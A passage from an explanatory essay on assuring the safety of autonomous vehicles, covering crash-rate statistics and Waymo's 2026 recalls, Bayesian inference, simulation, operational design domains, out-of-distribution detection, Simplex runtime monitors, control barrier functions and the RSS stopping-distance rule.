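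The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the human rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would have 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, and a fleet exactly as dangerous would have none about a third of the time. Waymo considers even its larger mileage insufficient for a separate test of deaths. Waymo's total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their calculation requires a record with no deaths and uses the national rate for all roads, whereas Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. If the human rate in the IIHS data also held for the larger total, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over that distance, so a meaningful comparison may soon be possible.

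Empty cars explain part of the difference in injuries. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS comparison, 31 involved a car with nobody in it. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Waymo replies that its cars' airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82%. Empty cars are therefore unlikely to account for most of the difference.

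The age of human-driven cars, which could also make Waymo look better, makes little difference to the comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% less frequent than for all human drivers and 90% less frequent than for drivers of newer cars with modern assistance systems.

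There are less data on individual groups of road users. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, with a confidence interval from 0.38 to 3.69. Because this estimate rests on three crashes, the true risk could be well under half the human level or more than three times as high. Waymo's longer record is reassuring, with 9 injury crashes involving cyclists compared with the 65 expected at the human rate. But for several years, the overall average looked excellent while nobody outside the company could have ruled out a shift of harm like the one in the minibus example.

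IIHS president David Harkey concludes in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". That seems right for injuries in these cities and on these roads. Teoh and colleagues note that outperforming human drivers does not by itself make a vehicle safe, since the human figures include drunk, distracted and aggressive driving. Waymo uses its safety case to decide what is safe enough before each release, not the crash comparison.

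### When the bound does not hold

The 3/n bound depends on its assumptions. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*) quotes a message in which Strigini defends the RAND calculation but explains that it assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same, and that the accident-free driving is the only evidence.

Software rarely stays the same for long. If the shuttle's developer issues an update every month, each version covers about 42,000 km. A month without a serious injury then shows only that the rate is below 3 ÷ 42,000, or about 720 serious injuries per 10 million km, when the target is one. To count kilometres from earlier versions, the developer needs a separate argument that the update has not made anything worse.

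Waymo, which has recalled its software several times, combines the miles from all its releases because each release alone would have too little data. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), an earlier study found 80% fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles, almost the same as the current 82%. The updates have probably not made the service much worse on average, though a rare new fault in the latest release would hardly change the combined figure.

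The test conditions also have to match the conditions of use. Suppose the fleet drives its 30 million km without snow, but snow covers the road for 2% of the distance it later drives in use. If the injury rate in snow is 100 times the normal rate, the overall rate roughly triples, and no amount of driving without snow would have revealed this. Waymo acknowledges that its current cities get no appreciable snowfall, so its record is not evidence about a campus in Minnesota.

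Finally, the calculation treats injuries as independent events. All twenty shuttles run the same software, so a bad map update could cause several accidents in one morning. If injuries came in groups of five, the groups would occur a fifth as often as single injuries, and the fleet would be more likely to have a clean record by luck. To support the same claim about the injury rate, it would need to drive 150 million kilometres without an injury, which would take 300 years.

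### Conservative Bayesian inference

The bound uses only the shuttle's driving record. Bayesian inference can also include what else engineers know about the shuttle. It starts with a "prior", which assigns probabilities to the possible injury rates before the test, and updates them with the results. But nobody can justify a probability for every possible injury rate of a new vehicle, and small differences in the prior can change the answer considerably.

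Littlewood, Strigini and other researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference to get around this. The assessor makes only a limited statement, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is at most one serious injury per 100 million km". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

Let p be the target rate, ε the lower rate in the assessor's statement, and θ the assessor's probability that the true rate is at most ε. The least favourable prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, because among the good rates this one makes a clean record least likely. It puts the remaining probability, 1 − θ, just above p, because among the rates that miss the target these make a clean record most likely. After n clean kilometres, the probability that the shuttle meets its target is then at least

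θe^(−εn) ÷ [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

With p at one injury per 10 million km and ε at one per 100 million km, reaching 95% takes this long:

| Probability before the test (θ) | Clean kilometres for 95% | Years for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33 million | 65 |
| 90% | 8.3 million | 17 |
| 94% | 2.1 million | 4 |

An assessor who starts with 50% confidence gains nothing over the simple bound, while one who starts with 90% saves more than 40 years. But the second assessor had nearly all of that confidence from the start, and a clean first year raises it only from 90% to 90.4%. A serious injury in that year would cut it to below 50%, because an injury that early is about ten times as likely at the target rate as at the lower one.

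The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the prior, which has to rest on evidence other than the test kilometres, or the assessor would count them twice. For the shuttle, that evidence could include a verified speed limiter, brake tests and the record of an earlier version, with reasons why the changes since then are harmless. Ideally, the assessor's own judgements would have a track record. If nine out of ten earlier systems with similar evidence had turned out to be that safe, the assessor would have grounds for being 90% sure. Makers of aircraft components can draw on decades of service history, but few developers of learned components have anything comparable, and 90% confidence in a rate ten times better than the target is a bold claim to make from engineering judgement alone. An assurance case can at least set out the reasons for that confidence, though turning confidence in an argument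 into a number is also difficult.

### What simulation adds

A simulator can put the shuttle through more dangerous situations in a night than it would meet in a century on campus. Op den Camp and de Gelder explain how to estimate risk from these simulations. Analysts use recorded traffic to find how often each scenario in a set occurs, then simulate each one many times, varying conditions such as speed and distance. For each scenario, they multiply its frequency by the probability of a crash and the severity of the consequences, then add up the results.

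For example, traffic recordings might suggest that a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 2,000 times per 10 million km. If one simulated run in 10,000 ends in a serious injury, this scenario contributes 0.2 serious injuries. Cyclists might cut in front of the shuttle 10,000 times, with a serious injury in one run out of 100,000, which adds 0.1. The total of 0.3 is below the target of one, and the computation may take a few days instead of 60 years.

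Each number in that sum can be wrong. If pedestrians step out ten times as often as the recordings suggest, the first scenario alone contributes two injuries, twice the permitted total. An omitted scenario contributes nothing, like a missing row in a risk register. Op den Camp and de Gelder call the number of possible scenarios "virtually infinite" and want organisations to link their scenario databases because no single database covers enough.

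The simulated crash probabilities depend on models of the sensors, the vehicle, the weather and the people. Op den Camp and de Gelder require developers to validate these models, as well as the tools that select scenarios and generate tests. Braking is fairly easy to validate, since a team can compare simulated and real stopping distances in an empty car park. Validation is harder for a learned detector, because it may react to details of a real camera image that the simulator does not reproduce, such as glare on a wet windscreen.

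The zero-failure bound also applies here. Suppose a team stages 100 encounters on a test track, repeats them in the simulator, and finds that the detector responds the same way in both every time. The team can claim with 95% confidence that the track and simulator results differ in fewer than 3% of such encounters. But the simulated probability of a serious injury was one in 10,000. If the detector missed real pedestrians in even a small part of that 3%, the true risk could be many times the estimate. More track tests would help, but they are slow and expensive, and the rarest situations are the hardest to stage realistically.

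Simulation is still the best available evidence on some subjects, including deaths. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in their place. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results show that the system might prevent many of the deaths that humans cause. They cannot show how many new deaths the system would cause, because the sample contains only crashes that humans had.

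A simulated crash is usually more informative than a simulated success. Engineers can check whether the crash also happens on a test track and fix the cause, even if the simulator is inaccurate in other respects. A long run of successes supports a claim about safety only if the simulator's models are right in all the situations that matter. Developers can make the models easier to check by limiting the situations the vehicle is allowed to enter.

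## Operating limits: where and when the system may work

Developers record the permitted situations in an operational design domain (ODD), the set of operating conditions for which they specifically designed a system. An ODD can restrict the place, weather and time of day, and can require certain kinds of road or traffic to be present or absent. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) quotes this definition, the usual one, from SAE J3016, the car industry's vocabulary for driving automation.

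A safety claim then only has to hold inside the ODD. If the shuttle never drives in snow, it matters much less that none of its 30 million test kilometres were in snow.

### Writing an ODD

ISO 34503, a 2023 standard on specifying operational design domains (ODDs), sorts operating conditions into scenery (roads, junctions and other fixed features), environmental conditions (such as weather, light and radio connections) and dynamic elements (other road users and the vehicle's own motion). Each condition needs a checkable limit, because people interpret "no bad weather" differently.

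Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance wrote such limits for a car that parks itself. They started from a hazard, such as failing to detect an object, and worked back to the conditions that could contribute to it. Then they gave each condition a unit and a range. In their table, rain is light below 0.25 cm per hour and heavy from 0.77 cm per hour, and the densest of five fog classes means visibility below 60 m.

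The shuttle's developers can borrow these classes, but they have to work out which ones the shuttle can handle. Suppose they want it to stop at least 5 m short of any pedestrian. On dry ground it detects pedestrians at 20 m and stops in 12 m, which leaves 8 m. In moderate rain, tests show that it brakes at only 2.5 m/s² and that the detector's range falls to 12.5 m. At 8 m/s it would need 4 + 8² ÷ (2 × 2.5) = 16.8 m to stop, which is more than the detector's range. At 5 m/s it needs 2.5 + 5 = 7.5 m, which leaves exactly 5 m. The ODD can therefore allow moderate rain, but only at speeds up to 5 m/s.

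A short ODD for the shuttle might look like this:

| Condition | Limit | How the shuttle or its operator checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Mapped campus loop with six stops | Satellite position and map |
| Time | Weekdays in term, 8:00 to 18:00, except graduation day | Clock and events calendar |
| Light | At least 108 lux | Light sensor |
| Rain | Below 0.25 cm/h at up to 8 m/s; below 0.77 cm/h at up to 5 m/s | Rain sensor |
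| Fog | Visibility of at least 244 m | Campus weather station |
| Road surface | No snow, ice or standing water | Thermometer, weather service and an inspection each morning |
| Other road users | At most 20 people within 20 m | Pedestrian detector |
| The shuttle itself | Sensors and brakes pass their self-test; the link to the remote operator works | Self-test |

Excluding graduation day means nobody has to specify how the shuttle should behave in that day's crowds, but it also leaves the campus without a shuttle on the day it has the most visitors.

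The ban on operating in snow keeps the shuttle away from students on sledges, even if nobody on the team thought of sledges. This protection against unlisted hazards is the best feature of an operational design domain (ODD).

The limit on other road users is the weakest, because the shuttle checks it with the same detector that might miss people. If 30 people are standing around the shuttle and the detector finds only half of them, the shuttle counts 15 and keeps driving.

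The developers also have to decide whether the ODD permits conditions that the table doesn't mention, such as smoke from a barbecue. If it permits everything it doesn't exclude, the shuttle will drive through smoke even though nobody has tested it in smoke. Excluding everything that isn't listed is safer in theory, but the shuttle can only follow that rule if it can detect the smoke.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance suggest refining the limits automatically, by training a decision tree (a learned set of if-then rules) on simulated drives. Their example is a good reason to have an engineer check the result. One rule places the car outside the ODD above about 44 km/h, but another places it inside above about 57 km/h if the rain is not too heavy. In heavier rain at that speed, the car is inside the ODD when visibility is up to 2.6 km but outside it when visibility is better. The published rules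 may leave out a condition, but rules like these could also just reflect which drives the simulator happened to produce.

In California, an ODD is also part of a company's permit. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* reports that on 21 November 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a larger ODD for the company's robotaxis, adding areas including San Diego and Sacramento. The DMV can also shrink an ODD, and did so a year later.

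### From a sensor reading to a stop

While driving, the shuttle has to keep measuring the conditions and comparing them with the limits. When it detects that it is leaving its ODD, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as being parked at the roadside.

Suppose the shuttle is driving at 5 m/s in moderate rain when a storm arrives. The nearest lay-by may be up to 200 m away, a 40 s drive. If rain on this campus can intensify by 0.3 cm/h per minute, it can increase by 0.2 cm/h in that time. The shuttle must therefore head for the lay-by when the rain reaches 0.57 cm/h, so that it arrives before the rain reaches the limit of 0.77 cm/h. If the shuttle starts the manoeuvre only at the limit, it will spend some time outside its ODD.

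Some exits from the operating limits come with less warning than others. The end of the mapped loop and the 18:00 limit are known in advance. Fog may take minutes to thicken, but a burst water pipe can flood the road between two trips.

A minimal-risk manoeuvre still carries some risk. If the shuttle stops in its lane, it may block an ambulance or cause a cyclist to swerve into traffic. If it continues to the lay-by, it drives for up to 40 s in conditions it may not be able to handle. In rain the lay-by is probably the better choice, but if the front camera has failed, the shuttle should stop where it is. The developers have to make this choice for each kind of exit and each stretch of road. Some designs give the manoeuvre to a simpler, better verified controller, an arrangement known as the Simplex architecture.

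### Noticing unfamiliar inputs

A cheap instrument can measure rain, but no instrument measures whether a camera image resembles the images a network was trained on. Developers check this with software, using a technique called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. In one common method, they run the training images through the network and record the values it computes internally. In operation, the software calculates how far each new image's values are from the recorded ones and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

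Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, explain why checking that an input falls within the operational design domain (ODD) is not enough. In their example, a network reads traffic signs in a car for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the car's ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but the network may not have learned that sign because few training images show it. The network can also fail to learn a sign because of how the developers set up the training, even when its overall scores look excellent.

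OOD detection is most likely to work on changes that affect the whole image. Hodge and colleagues describe "covariate shift", in which the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. This happens, for example, when developers train a network on daytime images and then use it at night. A blurred camera or a worn mounting that vibrates can have the same effect. The network may then fail to recognise a pedestrian in a blurred image, even though "pedestrian" is still the right answer.

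It is hard to choose a threshold that catches unfamiliar images without causing too many false alarms. If the shuttle's camera takes 10 images a second, it takes 36,000 an hour. A threshold that flags 1% of ordinary images would cause 360 false alarms an hour, and the shuttle would hardly move. Cutting this to one an hour requires a much higher threshold, which will also miss more unfamiliar images. Waiting for ten alarms in a row would prevent some false alarms, but it takes a second, in which the shuttle travels 8 m and uses up its whole safety margin on dry ground. Ten successive images are also nearly identical, so a false alarm on one will often repeat on the rest.

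Measured detection rates are hard to interpret because they depend on which unfamiliar images the testers chose. Suppose the software flags all 300 images of horses that a team shows it. By the rule of three, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the software misses fewer than 1% of similar horse images. The test doesn't measure how often the software misses sledges, and the team can't collect a representative sample of things that nobody has thought of.

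The OOD software can also miss a dangerous input that looks familiar, because it measures how far an input is from the training data, not whether the network's answer is right. Suppose one of the shuttle's stops has a poster with a life-size photograph of a student. In thousands of training images, people correctly labelled the figure "not a pedestrian", and the network learned to ignore human figures in that spot. One morning, a real student stands in front of the poster. The image is very close to the training images, so the software raises no alarm, and the detector ignores the student.

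OOD detection also raises alarms when the detector is working. Purple lights for a student festival might set off alarms all evening while the detector finds every pedestrian. OOD detection is still worth having, since it is reasonable to be cautious about an unfamiliar image, but the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that the detector is working.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo's experience on American freeways in 2026 is a useful test of operating limits because the company restricted its cars, relaxed the restriction, and then had to restrict them again.

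On 11 April, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned freeway construction zone, and five more such entries followed on 19 April. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the agency, the company then restricted freeway driving until it had introduced "operational mitigations", including better awareness of freeway closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and on 8 June decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. It began installing new software on 16 June and began resuming freeway service on 25 June.

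The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight compared with other hazards, and slow the car down if it might be in one. Waymo also changed how it identifies planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a later NHTSA notice that lists at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but within days three cars entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California.

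| Entries | Waymo's response |
|---|---|
| Phoenix, 11 and 19 April: six | Freeway restrictions, then operational mitigations |
| Bay Area, 18 May: seven | Freeway restrictions, recall and new software |
| 1 October to 6 November: at least eight | Software update |
| Burlingame, a few days later: three | Halt to all US freeway driving and a new recall |

From 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" from repeated entries into zones where people were working (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). It did this by adding a restriction to Waymo's permit (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets too. It filed the new recall, covering 4,488 vehicles, on 19 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls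 On The Same Day*). Waymo was still working on the remedy and knew of no collisions or injuries from these closed-lane events (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*).

A car can obey the limit "stay off freeways" with a map and its own position, so the limit works even if the perception software misidentifies everything around the car. To obey "stay out of closed lanes", the car needs either an up-to-date list of closures or the ability to recognise a closure from signs and cones. A list would help with planned work like that in Phoenix, but not with a lane that somebody closed ten minutes ago.

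Recognition may not have been the only problem. Waymo attributes the May entries to software that failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. If the priorities were wrong, the car might have identified the cones correctly and driven between them anyway, which better perception would not fix.

OOD detection would probably not have helped much either, because cones are familiar objects to these cars. According to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, Waymo said in May that its cars navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. That is at least 380,000 times over the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, so the 13 reported entries amount to about one in 29,000. The rate on freeways could be many times higher, because the total includes zones on ordinary streets, where the cars may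 do much better.

Twelve of those 13 entries happened on two days, presumably because cars with the same software met the same closures and made the same mistake. A week without an entry was therefore weak evidence that a fix had worked, since there might have been no closures of that kind.

I think the restrictions were the most reliable part of Waymo's response, and the decisions to lift them were the weakest. The cars could check the restrictions from a map. Each time Waymo let them back on the freeway, it relied instead on a claim about what the new software would recognise and how it would react. Waymo had reasons to believe the claim each time, but more entries followed.

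### Flooded roads

Another Waymo recall in May 2026 shows a different weakness, in how cars respond to hazards they have detected. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road could detect a lane that might be too flooded to cross and slow down, but fail to stop. The Washington Times (2026) reported that an empty car did this on 20 April on a San Antonio road with a 40 mph limit. The flood swept the car away, but nobody was hurt.

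Waymo tightened the weather limits on where its cars could operate and updated their maps while it worked on a permanent fix. NHTSA records that all 3,791 affected vehicles had these changes by 20 April. A month later, several Waymo cars still ran into floodwater in Atlanta, and the company paused its service there. Weather limits reduce the chance of meeting a flood, but flash floods can arrive before they are forecast, and the car then depends on the same response that failed in San Antonio.

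### Operating limits for general AI systems

A driving ODD works best when an instrument can check its limits, as a rain sensor can for wet weather. A general-purpose language model can answer questions on almost any subject, and there is no obvious instrument for checking whether a question falls within its limits.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, nevertheless proposes ODDs for such models. Khlaaf argues that evaluating a model's safety for every conceivable task is intractable, and that established safety practice would not attempt it. Aviation regulators, for instance, approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, not "generic" vehicles for all purposes. Khlaaf says developers should likewise define how people will use the model and assess the risks of each intended use separately.

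Khlaaf's ODD has five categories:

- **Application:** the field of use, such as health, law or journalism.
- **Users and agents:** everyone involved, including the people whose data the system uses and any humans who check its output.
- **Vector:** the part of the system through which a hazard arises, such as the training data or the interface.
- **Protected characteristics:** traits such as race, age or disability, since harms may fall unequally on different groups.
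- **Assets:** what the organisation could lose, such as data, money or equipment.

Assessors go through the categories and ask which hazards their combinations could create. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training images under-represent darker skin. Assessors who combine "health", "training data" and "race" will identify the risk that the classifier mistakes a cancer on darker skin for something harmless, which a test of average accuracy could easily miss.

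This seems clearly a better way to organise a risk assessment than asking whether a model is safe in general. It is also a lot of work. Khlaaf lists 17 fields of application, so a model sold for all of them would need at least 17 assessments. The developer of a general model often doesn't know what its customers will do with it, so much of the work would fall to the customers, who know the use but may know little about the model. Khlaaf also leaves out the likelihood of each hazard because nobody yet has good methods for estimating it, so the assessments can't reliably rank the risks they list.

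The proposal is less convincing as a safety envelope. The shuttle's ODD is useful in operation because the shuttle can detect when it is leaving the ODD. Suppose the university uses a language model to answer questions about the shuttle, and its ODD permits timetables, stops and lost property but excludes medical advice. A student writes: "I missed the last shuttle and I feel dizzy, is it OK to walk to the clinic?" The question is about both transport and health. Each message has to be classified as inside or outside the ODD, and at thousands of messages a day the classifier will probably be another learned model, which can also make mistakes. Some users will also disguise their questions on purpose, a problem the shuttle does not have when detecting rain.

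Testing cannot cover every possible input either. If a model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ possible messages of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are far too many sensible ones to list, and a harmless message can differ from a dangerous one by a single word.

A minimal risk condition is also harder to define. The assistant can decline to answer and refer the student to a human, which is usually fine for a question about lost property, but refusing could be the worst response to a student who is about to faint. If a model that acts on a computer stops halfway through moving the university's records to another server, it may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished or never started.

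Limits on what the system can do are much easier to enforce than limits on what people may ask it. If the university gives the assistant read-only access to the timetable and no way to send emails or change bookings, ordinary software can enforce those limits whatever anyone types. They put a firm limit on one kind of damage, as a cap on steering force does in a car, though they would not stop the assistant from giving bad medical advice. For general AI systems, Khlaaf's categories could help developers decide which of these limits they need.

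## Runtime monitors and backup controllers

An operational design domain limits where and when the shuttle drives, but the learned controller can still take a dangerous action within those limits. Engineers guard against this with a runtime monitor and a backup controller. The monitor checks during operation whether the system is inside its safety envelope. The backup controller, which is simpler and better verified than the learned one, takes over when the monitor triggers it.

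### The Simplex architecture

The usual way to combine these components is the Simplex architecture. Engineers first used it to try out new, complex controllers on critical systems, according to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. Today the untrusted controller is often a neural network. Suppose the shuttle chooses an action every 0.1 s and a fallen branch lies ahead. Each choice then goes through these steps:

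1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as holding 8 m/s.
2. The monitor uses a physical model to predict the shuttle's position and speed one step later.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup controller could still stop the shuttle in time from there.
4. If it could, the proposed action goes to the motor and brakes. If it couldn't, the backup controller takes over immediately, while it can still prevent the collision.
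5. The backup controller keeps control until the system has settled, and then the monitor hands control back.

The shuttle needs 12 m to stop from 8 m/s. At 13 m from the branch, holding its speed for one step would bring it to 12.2 m, so the monitor allows the step. Another step would bring it to 11.4 m, too close to stop in time. The backup controller therefore takes over at 12.2 m and stops the shuttle 0.2 m short of the branch.

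Developers don't have to verify the learned controller for this to work, because the monitor lets its proposals through only if the shuttle can still stop afterwards. They instead have to verify the monitor, the backup controller and everything these rely on, including the brakes, the sensors and the physical model.

Handing control back from the backup controller too early can make a system unstable. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* that rapid switching between two controllers can have this effect even if each controller is stable on its own. They therefore require a minimum "dwell time" under the backup controller.

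The monitor also has to keep working when the learned software fails. Nesti and colleagues run both on one chip but in isolated compartments, with the sensors, brakes and monitor on the protected side. If the neural network's output arrives too late, the system can switch to the backup controller.

The monitor must also be able to override the learned controller. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a simulated drive in which animals crossed the road. A monitor requested braking, but the car's software gave the original plan a higher score and followed it. The car braked later and still hit the animals.

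### The recoverable set

The recoverable set contains every state from which the backup controller can bring the system to safety without breaking a safety limit. The shuttle's state is its speed and its distance to the obstacle. On dry ground, a state is in the set if the distance is at least 4 m at 4 m/s, 7.5 m at 6 m/s or 12 m at 8 m/s.

A state is recoverable only if the system can return to normal without breaking a safety limit on the way. Control engineers call the states from which a controller eventually returns the system to normal the controller's "region of attraction", and some of these states aren't recoverable. The 2025 paper by Jäger and colleagues concerns a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its planned path on a pavement. If the robot would swing 1.3 m out before returning to the path, its state is in the region of attraction but isn't recoverable, because the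 robot would exceed the 1 m limit.

A backup controller that guarantees only eventual recovery may act too late. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) criticise existing backup controllers for lacking a recovery deadline and design controllers that have one.

For most machines, engineers can only estimate the recoverable set. If their estimate is too large, the backup controller takes over too late, so they aim for an estimate that lies entirely inside the true set and accept that the backup controller will sometimes take over unnecessarily.

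The calculation can be slow, but engineers can do most of it beforehand. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026), this advance work took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each controller setting. During driving, the monitor needed 0.03 ms per decision on average. But the robot's state was just two numbers, its sideways distance from the path and its heading, while a shuttle among twenty pedestrians has a far more complicated state.

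### Adjusting actions with control barrier functions

A control barrier function lets a monitor correct an action instead of switching controllers. It is a formula, h, whose value is positive when the system is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. A safety filter then permits only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a constant that the engineers choose. The safety margin h can therefore shrink only in proportion to what is left of it, so it can approach zero but not cross it. Among the permitted actions, the filter picks the one closest to the learned controller's proposal.

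Suppose the shuttle must stay at least 2 m from the branch. If d is the distance, then h = d − 2, and h shrinks at the shuttle's speed v. The condition becomes v ≤ α(d − 2). With α = 0.5 per second, and ignoring reaction time, the filter sets these limits:

| Distance to the branch | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 18 m | 8 m/s |
| 12 m | 5 m/s |
| 6 m | 2 m/s |
| 2 m | 0 m/s |

The shuttle starts slowing at 18 m and stops gently, which standing passengers will prefer to a hard stop that begins at 12 m.

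But α has to suit the brakes. With α = 1, the filter lets the shuttle continue at 8 m/s until it is 10 m away, then requires braking at 8 m/s², twice the brakes' maximum. No available action satisfies the condition, so the mathematical guarantee no longer applies.

Jäger and colleagues (2026) prefer Simplex partly for this reason. They also object that filters can switch on and off rapidly near the limit, which wears out motors, and that solving an optimisation problem at every step may take too long. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines with learned components, concludes that a safety filter needs a fallback for when the optimisation fails. A developer who chooses a filter may therefore need a backup controller anyway.

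### The stopping-distance rule

Both methods need a definition of "too close". The best-known one for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. For a car that follows another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ (2b) − w² ÷ (2c),

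or zero if this comes out negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and w the speed of the front car. The rear car has a response time ρ, during which it may accelerate by at most a, and afterwards it brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at c or less.

The formula describes a bad case in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as c while the rear car is still accelerating. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third is its braking distance. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which gives the rear car extra room. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a rear car that starts at a safe distance and brakes as required whenever the distance becomes unsafe never hits the front car. The formal verification of RSS in *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) covers this rule and a similar one for cars driving towards each other.

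A stationary obstacle has w = 0, so the last term disappears. If the shuttle also holds its speed during the response time, then a = 0, which leaves

d = vρ + v² ÷ (2b).

The same result follows from basic mechanics. The shuttle travels vρ before the brakes act. Braking then takes v ÷ b seconds at an average speed of v ÷ 2, which adds a distance of v² ÷ (2b). With the shuttle's values for dry ground, the total is again 12 m, well within the detector's range of 20 m.

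If the learned controller might be accelerating at 2 m/s² when the monitor intervenes, the full formula gives 14.4 m. The shuttle can still stop in time, but a monitor that used 12 m would act too late.

Wet leaves are a more serious problem. If they reduce braking to 1.6 m/s², the shuttle needs 4 + 64 ÷ 3.2 = 24 m to stop. Even if the detector finds a pedestrian at the full 20 m and the monitor reacts at once, the shuttle reaches that person at about 3.6 m/s (13 km/h). The proof is still correct, but it assumes stronger braking than the shuttle has on wet leaves. To stop within 20 m on this surface, the shuttle has to drive no faster than about 7.2 m/s, and it needs information about the leaves beforehand.

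Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set these values, and accept that the values may differ on wet or icy roads. They also describe a trade-off between caution and traffic flow. Suppose the shuttle follows a van and both travel at 8 m/s. If the van brakes at no more than 8 m/s², it travels at least 4 m before stopping, so the shuttle can follow at 12 − 4 = 8 m. If the shuttle has to allow for a van that could stop instantly, it needs the full 12 m. Such caution towards every vehicle on a busy road would hold up traffic.

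RSS is meant to keep the automated car from ever causing an accident, given reasonable assumptions about everyone else, but not to prevent all accidents. It includes a principle of taking care where visibility is limited, but it can't save a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van 6 m ahead.

### Experiments with learned controllers

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) tested a control barrier filter on a robot arm. The arm's learned controller turned camera images and written instructions into movements, and it often knocked over objects unrelated to its task. The filter surrounded the gripper, wrist and forearm with five imaginary ellipsoids and kept them away from another ellipsoid around the object.

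In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tested a Simplex monitor on a learned driver in a simulator. They made the driver miss an obstacle by replaying commands recorded on an empty road. The monitor used lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and braked to a full stop if it found an obstacle the driver missed.

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
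| Arm in simulation: attempts that disturbed the object | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| Arm in simulation: tasks completed | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Real arm: attempts that touched the object | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Real arm: tasks completed | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Car, obstacle in its lane: runs with a collision | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Car, harmless obstacle in the next lane: routes completed | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

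The filter on the arm more than halved the disturbances, with little apparent drop in completed tasks. But the overall completion rate doesn't show how the failures changed. In tests with motionless objects, the arm left the object alone but failed its task in about 22% of attempts, up from 1.5%. The filter had turned many collisions into safe failures, which is worthwhile if the object is a knife or a person's hand.

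A rate of 27% is far from a guarantee. Agarwal explains that the proof assumes a motionless object, exact measurements and continuous control, none of which the real system has. The filter also executes the learned controller's original action when it finds no permitted one. That seems a poor default, because it leaves the arm unprotected when it is in danger.

The ten collision-free runs in the driving experiment are weak evidence by themselves, since they are compatible with a collision rate of up to about 26%. Most of the confidence has to come from the proof, which assumes that the sensors and brakes work and that obstacles don't move towards the car, although pedestrians often do.

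### Perception errors that reach the monitor

A monitor can only act on what its sensors report. Suppose the shuttle's detector places a pedestrian 3 m further away than they are. The monitor triggers braking when the reported distance is 12 m, but the true distance is 9 m, and the shuttle hits the pedestrian at 4.9 m/s. If the developers know that the error never exceeds 3 m, they can set the threshold at 15 m. A larger threshold doesn't help if the detector misses the pedestrian completely.

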